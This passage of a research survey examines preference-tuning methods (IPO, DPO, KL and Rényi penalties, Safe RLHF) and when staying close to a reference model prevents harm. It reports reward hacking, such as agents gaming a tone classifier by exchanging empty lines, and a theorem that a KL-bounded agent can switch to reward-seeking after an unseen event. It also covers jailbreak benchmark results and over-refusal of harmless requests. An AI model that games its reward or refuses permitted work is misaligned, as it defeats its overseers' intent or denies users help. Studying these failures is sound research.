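The upper limit is tighter if the comparison responses come from the reference. The reference's average win rate against its own responses is one half, so Z is at least exp(1/(2β)). A response's probability can then grow by a factor of at most exp(1/(2β)), which is about 148 at β = 0.1, so a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can't rise above 0.015%. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that IPO does not assume Bradley-Terry.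 These bounds therefore hold even if people's preferences are cyclic.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either, so a response that no annotator has rated can still take almost all the probability.

The bound also covers only one response at a time. In a ten-turn conversation, the factors for the individual turns multiply, as they do for a quantilizer.

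### A model of trustworthy people is not the people

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question whether the reference model can stand in for the people it imitates. A developer may want a system that never does what trustworthy people would never do. But the penalty measures the system's distance from a model that imitates those people, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that the system will behave as they would.

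Suppose a company's staff never delete a customer's backups. An imitator with limited records can't rule out deletion, so it gives it a probability of one in a million. The divergence KL(staff, imitator) is about a millionth of a nat, which makes the imitator look almost perfect. Yet a policy within 10 nats of the imitator could delete the backups three times out of four, and its divergence from the staff would be infinite. This can happen because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points close to a third are fairly close to each other.

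Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. The theorem covers any event E that has not yet happened, and the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about people's behavior and construct a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, then switches to pursuing a near-maximal reward.
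2. The twin's program is longer only by the code that describes E, the reward and a search for a good plan. If this extra code takes Δ bits, the twin's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Because E has never happened, both hypotheses have fitted all the data equally well, and their relative weights have not changed.
4. After E, the imitator therefore still gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to reward-seeking behavior. A policy that adopts this behavior has a divergence of at most Δ × log 2 nats over its whole remaining lifetime.

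The limit doesn't depend on how safe the people were. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. To illustrate, they compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest such thing in your second month of life.

The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of the extra code small, but it includes a search procedure and Bayes' rule. If all the extra code took 200 bits, the limit would be 139 nats. But that limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, and an agent that diverges by only 0.05 nats per token passes it in under 3,000 tokens.

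### Paying once for silence

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model wrote the student's lines and served as the reference. The researchers trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as positive in tone.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore designed the policy network so that its total divergence over each 256-token conversation could not exceed a set limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

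The agents drifted toward saying nothing. An empty line from the teacher usually drew an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving a reliable reward of 0.5. When the agent was allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, most of that divergence occurred in its first few lines. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added very little divergence. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its allowance on the same strategy but followed it less consistently.

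GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Wins for "better" | Wins for "more complex or unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total divergence budget, the empty lines did not become less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. The average divergence per token had fallen, so a developer who watched only that average would have thought the agent was closer to its reference. The researchers recommend tracking the total divergence.

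If a policy always follows one pattern and its KL divergence from the base model is 10 nats, the base model follows that pattern about once in 22,000 times. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimated how often people do this, and the agent exploited the error.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that simple, unhumanlike behavior can have a low KL divergence from the reference model and that training can find it. It doesn't show that the best reward-seeking strategies are simple, which must be true for the danger described by the theorem to arise, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. The reward was also deliberately poor, and the resulting teacher was rude but not dangerous.

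### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit but change the reference. Their proposed imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human what to do.

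Suppose three hypotheses remain. They assign probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0% to deleting the backups, and 98%, 99% and 100% to keeping them. The imitator then never deletes the backups, keeps them 98% of the time, and asks for help the other 2%.

If the true description of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from them. A policy with finite divergence cannot take an action that the people never take. The protection is weaker for actions they take rarely. If they take an action once in a million times, a limit of 10 nats only guarantees that the policy takes it no more than 77% of the time.

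Nobody can run this imitator, since it has to compare all computable hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models could approximate the set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all overlook the same thing. The system would also sometimes have to wait for a human, although the probability of asking tends to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues expect any limit of this kind to restrict how far a system could surpass people. Their negative results concern an idealized imitator that no real language model matches.

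### When errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask how large a reward model's errors can get. They treat its score as true quality plus an error, and distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

When the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks toward zero. It does this by giving responses that score above a threshold t slightly more often. If these responses make up a share 10/t of the output, they add at least 10 to the average score. The table shows the divergence this takes when the reference's responses score above t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

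| Threshold t | Share of output above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that diverges this little from the reference has almost the same average quality, so its enormous score brings no real benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, since they prove that the model ends up about as good as the reference. But by the same argument, if harm is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy could raise its average harm without limit at almost no divergence.

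By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. A strong penalty then only reduces the improvement.

Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting for high scores can fail if the errors aren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every quality level but are large only for mediocre responses. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error, so selecting for high scores brings no improvement.

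Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on text from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and two models are a small sample. If the finding is general, heavy-tailed errors do not explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are dependent, so that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad in other ways.

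### Bounded rewards and stricter divergences

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If scores lie between 0 and 1, giving some response 1% of the time can add no more than 0.01 to the average. IPO's win rate is bounded in this way. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a similar bound in reinforcement learning, where its reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that a response beats a reference response. The paper attributes the method's stability to that bound.

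Bounding the reward has risks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward is no lower for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one. A bound also doesn't fix a judge that overrates rare bad responses, since the judge's scores in that example were always between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to Kwa and colleagues by changing the divergence instead. They use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

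1/(α − 1) × log of the average of (π/π_ref)^(α − 1) over the policy's responses

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of the coverage measure C(π), which chi-squared penalties restrain. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. Higher orders weight large ratios more heavily. The table shows the highest probability that a one-in-a-million event can reach under a limit on each divergence.

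| Divergence limited | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 12% | 77% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.16% | 15% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where a limit on KL divergence does not. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the proxy score closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did.

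A developer could get the same 2.2% by tightening a KL limit to 0.2 nats, but that would also block most useful training. A cap on the largest ratio leaves more room for moderate changes, but it is hard to apply to long texts because many small changes in wording can multiply into an enormous ratio, as in Kruzhilov's runs. Developers also can't find the largest ratio by sampling, because the response that has it may never appear.

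### Penalizing doubt instead of distance

If the purpose is to avoid relying on bad scores, a developer can penalize uncertain scores directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses whose reward estimates are uncertain in best-of-n sampling. Earlier work had kept the choice close to the reference instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes large policy gradients, which steers training toward flat regions where the proxy reward should be more accurate. It avoids a KL penalty on the grounds that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

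*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares policies trained with and without the KL penalty. Policies did much better with the penalty when the reward model was an ordinary one, but better without it when the reward model was trained to avoid overestimating. We would expect this if the penalty's main benefit were to make up for overestimated rewards, because with a reward model that avoids overestimating, the penalty would only limit improvement.

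Correcting rewards for uncertainty relies on the uncertainty estimate. If a reward model gives an unfamiliar response a wrong score with high confidence, the score gets no correction, but a distance penalty still applies to the response.

### Caution or inertia

Every guarantee in this area is relative to the reference. Capping the rate of some harm at ten times the reference's rate is useful if the reference causes that harm once in a million responses. But if the reference complies with 40% of dangerous requests, the cap rules out nothing, and the penalty for moving away from the reference works against training that would reduce the compliance rate, even when every annotator wants it reduced.

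The reason a behavior is rare in the reference model also matters. Deleting backups may be rare because competent people avoid it, in which case the low probability reflects knowledge that the preference labels may lack. A health warning on a fasting plan may be rare because people who wrote such plans online seldom included one. KL divergence does not distinguish between these reasons, so if both behaviors start out equally rare, making either one 1,000 times more likely adds the same penalty.

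Staying near the reference is a form of caution when the reference already behaves acceptably in the situation at hand, the labels or scores are unreliable further away, and the limit is tight enough to constrain the behavior of concern. A limit of ten nats may be reasonable for changing a writing style, but it does little to keep a one-in-a-million action rare.

Staying close to the reference preserves a fault if the first condition fails, and mostly preserves a habit if the second fails because people have labeled the policy's new responses or a program can check them. A developer might reasonably want strong protection against deleting backups and almost none against adding health warnings, but a training run with a single β applies the same penalty to both.

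## What should training do when agreement is unanimous and the stakes are high?

When every annotator prefers that a model refuse a dangerous request, a model at DPO's optimum never complies, but one at IPO's optimum sometimes does, because IPO's target margin for a unanimous pair is only 0.5/β. The table shows how often the IPO model complies when the reference model usually refuses and when it rarely does.

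| Reference refuses | Compliance, IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 0.45% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |

At a compliance rate of 0.45%, a chatbot that received a million such requests would comply with about 4,500 of them. Someone who kept resending the same request would have an even chance of succeeding within about 155 attempts.

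A developer who uses IPO can choose β to reach any compliance rate above zero. A rate of one in a million requires a β of 0.037 when training starts from the first reference model and 0.027 when it starts from the second. But if the whole training run uses 0.027, even a 60–40 vote for a health warning on a fasting plan moves the warning rate from 50% to 98%.

In a real training run, DPO only pushes the rejected response's probability toward zero, without reaching it. But a developer who is sure that the annotators are right has little reason to want the probability that IPO leaves on that response.

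### When everyone is wrong

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the combination is dangerous. One response warns the user, and the other is warm and reassuring. None of the annotators is a pharmacist, and they all prefer the reassuring response.

| Reference warns | Warning rate, IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 1% | 0% |
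| 99% | 98% | 40% | 0% |

The same regularization that left some harmful compliance in the first example now preserves some of the warnings. It preserves many only if β is large or the reference model was already very likely to warn. At β = 0.1, training reduces the warning rate from 60% in the reference model to 1%, so a setting that nearly eliminates harmful compliance also gives little protection against this mistake.

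Uncertainty about whether the annotators are right doesn't by itself justify a rate in between. Suppose they prefer refusal and are right with probability q. Complying when they are right costs H, and refusing when they are wrong costs R. If the model refuses with probability π, the expected cost is:

(1 − π) × q × H + π × (1 − q) × R

The cost is linear in π, so it is lowest at one end of the range. The model should always refuse if qH is greater than (1 − q)R and never refuse if it is smaller. If wrongly complying is 1,000 times as costly as wrongly refusing, always refusing is better as long as the annotators have more than about one chance in 1,000 of being right. By the same reasoning, the model should warn about the medicines even if the annotators are probably right that no warning is needed.

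A unanimous judgment should not always override the prior. Whether it should depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly follow the judgment or wrongly keep the prior, which a preference label doesn't record.

There are still reasons for restraint. A bias shared by annotators can affect thousands of pairs at once. And if the model sometimes gives the losing response, later annotators can compare the two again and notice if the original label was wrong. But a developer can keep an old model for testing, which allows the same comparison without giving users dangerous answers.

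### Three ways to get unanimous labels

Labels can be unanimous because people really agree, because each pair has only one label, or because the annotators share an error, such as a taste for long or flattering answers. The training loss is the same in all three cases.

Collecting more labels per pair helps with the second case, since a divided population soon produces a dissenting label. It helps much less with shared errors. Suppose annotators independently choose the better response 90% of the time, except on 5% of pairs, where a shared bias makes them all choose the worse one.

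| Labels, all in agreement | Probability that they favor the worse response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | 55% |

As more people agree on a label, the probability that it is wrong falls at first, because random mistakes rarely coincide, but then it rises. Thirty independent people who each make mistakes 10% of the time would all choose the better response on only about 4% of pairs, so perfect agreement among thirty starts to look like a sign of shared bias. On easier questions, where people make random mistakes only 1% of the time, ten matching labels would be wrong 5.5% of the time, and no number of labels would bring that below 5%.

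AI judges can have the same problem. Ten labels from one model all reflect that model's biases, and using several models helps only if their biases differ.

Ferrara and colleagues show that if annotators judge enough of the same pairs, their votes determine how biased each annotator is relative to the others. The votes can identify someone who likes long answers more than the other annotators do, but they can't determine the annotators' average taste for length. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of baseline a normative decision. Their correction also fails for an annotator who chose the longer answer every time, because the estimated bias grows without limit, much as DPO's margin does.

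Real agreement can also go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose AI assistants learn their values and then pull them back toward what the assistants have learned. Let α be the strength of that pull, λ the speed at which an assistant updates, and w the speed at which people adapt to new conditions. Suppose the values that suit those conditions move by v at each step. An assistant then trails its user by v/λ. If we leave out random variation and differences between neighbors, the user trails the new conditions by:

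(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. If the pull is four times the updating speed, the gap is five times as large. In this model, people and their assistants can agree closely while neither matches the world around them. The model is theoretical, and α measures influence on users, not a KL penalty, but it suggests a reason not to make today's unanimous vote permanent.

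### The unanimity condition

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. One of its basic conditions, Pareto optimality, requires that if every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note that every standard voting method meets this condition in the classical setting. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can violate it.

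Their proof concerns linear rewards, where each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a small example of what goes wrong. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Annotator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
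| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The only annotator gives safety twice the weight of helpfulness, and so ranks A first, C second and B last. Suppose the reward model's weights have a fixed overall size. Both comparisons with A involve a large difference in helpfulness, so training puts nearly all the weight on helpfulness to widen the reward gaps in those comparisons. B then gets a higher reward than C, although the annotator prefers C.

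Removing the limit on the weights would let enough training produce the right order if there were only one annotator, but it may not help when there are several. Large weights increase the loss on pairs that annotators disagree about, so their disagreement also limits the weights. Disagreement about some responses can therefore lead training to reverse a unanimous preference about others.

Earlier work that Ge and colleagues cite found that Bradley-Terry training satisfies the condition when each response can have any reward. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that making a reward model more flexible does not necessarily fix the failure, which persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable bounds on their parameters. Their construction for quadratic rewards uses eight responses and three voters, who agree about only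 one pair. The positions of the other responses determine the reward function, which then gives the higher reward to the response that all three voters ranked lower. These cases are carefully arranged, and the proofs do not establish how often real reward models reverse unanimous votes.

There are several ways to restore the condition for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it holds, under some further assumptions, if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally and the two responses always differ by the same amount. Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. Among the responses that a linear reward can place in the next position without contradicting a unanimous preference, the rule picks the one with the best record in majority votes.

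In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) require a response that annotators unanimously prefer to have a higher reward than the alternative, by at least a minimum margin. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Where no weighted sum can meet this requirement, they add corrections to the rewards of individual responses and keep the total correction as small as possible. New responses have no such corrections, so a second version also penalizes violations that the weighted sum makes without them. On a dataset with individual annotators' labels, this version violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than Bradley-Terry training.

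Even when a reward satisfies the unanimity condition, the model may not behave as the voters want. If everyone prefers refusal, IPO ranks refusal above compliance. But if the reference model refuses 1% of the time, the best policy makes refusal more likely than compliance only when β is below about 0.11.

### Who has to agree?

Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. They argue that this makes the condition more useful, because a handful of principles will agree more often than a large group of people. The people who write the principles then decide which agreements are binding. When annotators are the voters, whoever recruits and instructs them has that power.

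The case for treating unanimous agreement as binding also depends on what the labels mean. Ge and colleagues distinguish labels that are noisy estimates of a common truth from labels that express legitimate differences in values. They think the conditions of social choice suit the second kind better. If everyone affected by a choice wants the same thing, overriding them needs a strong justification. But a hundred people who confidently agree on whether two medicines interact can all be wrong.

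People can also agree for mistaken reasons that they would drop if they talked to each other. Suppose one annotator wants the model to refuse a request only because they think it is illegal, and another only because they think it is harmful. The request is neither. The first annotator knows it is harmless, and the second knows it is legal. Both choose the refusal, but both would prefer a full answer if they shared what they know.

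### Changing what annotators record, or where the penalty applies

A developer could ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response. This would distinguish a request that everyone finds alarming from one where everyone slightly prefers a shorter answer. But this only works if people use the scale consistently, which Ziegler and colleagues found they struggle to do. It also wouldn't expose an error that all the annotators share, since they could all strongly prefer the wrong response.

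Another option is to vary the penalty by topic. A developer might use a β of 0.03 for requests about weapons and 1 for medical questions that the annotators aren't qualified to judge. Someone would have to sort the prompts and decide in advance whether to trust the annotators or the reference model on each topic. The sorting could also miss jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, because they often disguise their topic.

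### Measuring harm separately

Safe RLHF separates harm from the general preference vote. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes it, annotators give separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first set trains a reward model. The second trains a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher score. The policy then solves:

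maximize: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref), subject to: average cost ≤ d

According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training enforces the limit by subtracting λ × (cost − d) from the reward and adjusting the weight λ during training. A developer sets the threshold d in advance, which makes the tolerance for harm explicit. Relying on β instead leaves that tolerance implicit. The annotators and the instructions they follow determine what counts as harm.

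But a limit on the average cost can allow a lot of harm. If the cost model gives every safe response −1 and every harmful one +1, a threshold of 0 allows half of all responses to be harmful. A threshold of −0.99 still allows one in 200.

Unanimous labels can also cause problems in the cost model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how Safe RLHF fits costs to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, unanimous labels imply an infinite difference in cost, as they do in reward. The paper assumes that the true costs lie within a fixed range.

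*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the constraint. One is designed to give high confidence that the trained model satisfies the limit, and the other constrains the distribution of costs rather than only the average. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

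Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, add a fixed penalty, C, for any response that a labeler marks as unsafe. Let p be the share of annotators who find the safe response in a pair more helpful than the unsafe one. The best policy then has:

new odds of the safe response = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) × exp(C/β)

Suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time, and only 10% of annotators find refusal more helpful than compliance (p = 0.1). At β = 0.1, a safety penalty C of about 4 limits compliance to one in a million responses. But if every annotator finds compliance more helpful, p is 0 and no finite C is enough.

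In practice, Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by editing the data, as does an earlier method, SafeDPO. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. Whoever assigns the safety flags can therefore override any number of helpfulness votes with a single flag. The edited dataset still contains pairs in which both responses are refusals. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on such pairs could lower refusal rates.

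They also varied C from 5 to 50 when training a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A value of 30 gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness. From 40 upward, the share of harmless responses fell, so a larger penalty for harm did not reliably make the model safer.

### Safety experiments that vary the loss or β

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, come close to testing unanimous safety labels. They trained eight open models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks each response as safe or unsafe. They used those marks to choose the preferred response in each pair, so the labels consistently favored safety. They measured how often malicious prompts produced unsafe answers and how often the models refused harmless ones.

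IPO made the models only slightly safer but rarely caused them to refuse harmless requests. DPO and SafeDPO made them much safer but caused more unnecessary refusals and lowered answer quality. This fits the calculation for the refusal example. But each method used the default settings from its own paper, so the difference may come partly from β rather than the loss.

They also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama-3.1, but this did not predictably control how far either method moved the model from the reference. At a β of 0.01, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed, which made its safety score uninformative. The comparison did not include IPO.

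Their own loss, Suan, depends on the policy's odds between the two responses, whereas IPO depends on the change in those odds from the reference. Suan also has a separate term that penalizes changes in each response's probability. For the refusal example at their preferred settings, I calculate that Suan's optimum refuses about 92% of the time from a 60% reference and 90% from a 1% reference. With IPO at β = 0.1, the corresponding rates are 99.6% and 60%. Suan's result thus depends far less on the starting point, but it complies more often than IPO's when the reference is already fairly safe. In the experiments, Suan was safer than IPO and refused fewer harmless requests than DPO.

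In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and IPO at the same nominal β of 0.1. They trained an attacker model, which rewrote requests to provoke mistakes, together with a defender model, which learned to answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. An AI judge compared the defender's responses throughout training. DPO is the main version of their method and IPO is a variant. The first three results columns give the rate of harmful responses on sets of adversarial prompts, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

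| Model | Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IPO | 9.6% | 6.3% | 43.3% | 78.8% |

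DPO and IPO performed almost equally well on Qwen. On Llama, IPO answered more of the harmless requests but also gave harmful responses to 10.9% of the plain harmful requests from HarmBench, compared with 3.1% for DPO.

From the optimum alone, we would expect a larger difference. The results may be similar partly because training ran for at most 1,000 steps, so DPO probably stopped far from its limit. The IPO loss may be another reason. As printed, it multiplies the margin by β before comparing it with 1/(2β), which makes the target for the margin 50 instead of 5. If the code does the same, IPO restrained the model only very weakly in this experiment.

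A large margin on unanimous pairs doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes trying to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests using DPO at β = 0.1. Each pair contrasted a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. After training, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, but its freely generated answers did not change, even on the training prompts. The loss compares complete texts, so it can fall while the first token of the refusal remains unlikely, and the model's behavior depends on which token it produces first.

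Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, find that overfitting limits how much DPO improves a model's safety. They attribute the overfitting to the model understanding one response in a pair better than the other, so they adjust how strongly it trains on each response.

No study seems to have tested the effect of unanimity directly. Researchers would need many labels per pair to separate pairs on which people agree from pairs that look unanimous only because they have a single label. They could then train on each group with DPO and IPO at several values of β, starting from reference models that refuse often and ones that rarely do. To learn when restraint helps, they would also need pairs where experts know the unanimous answer is wrong.
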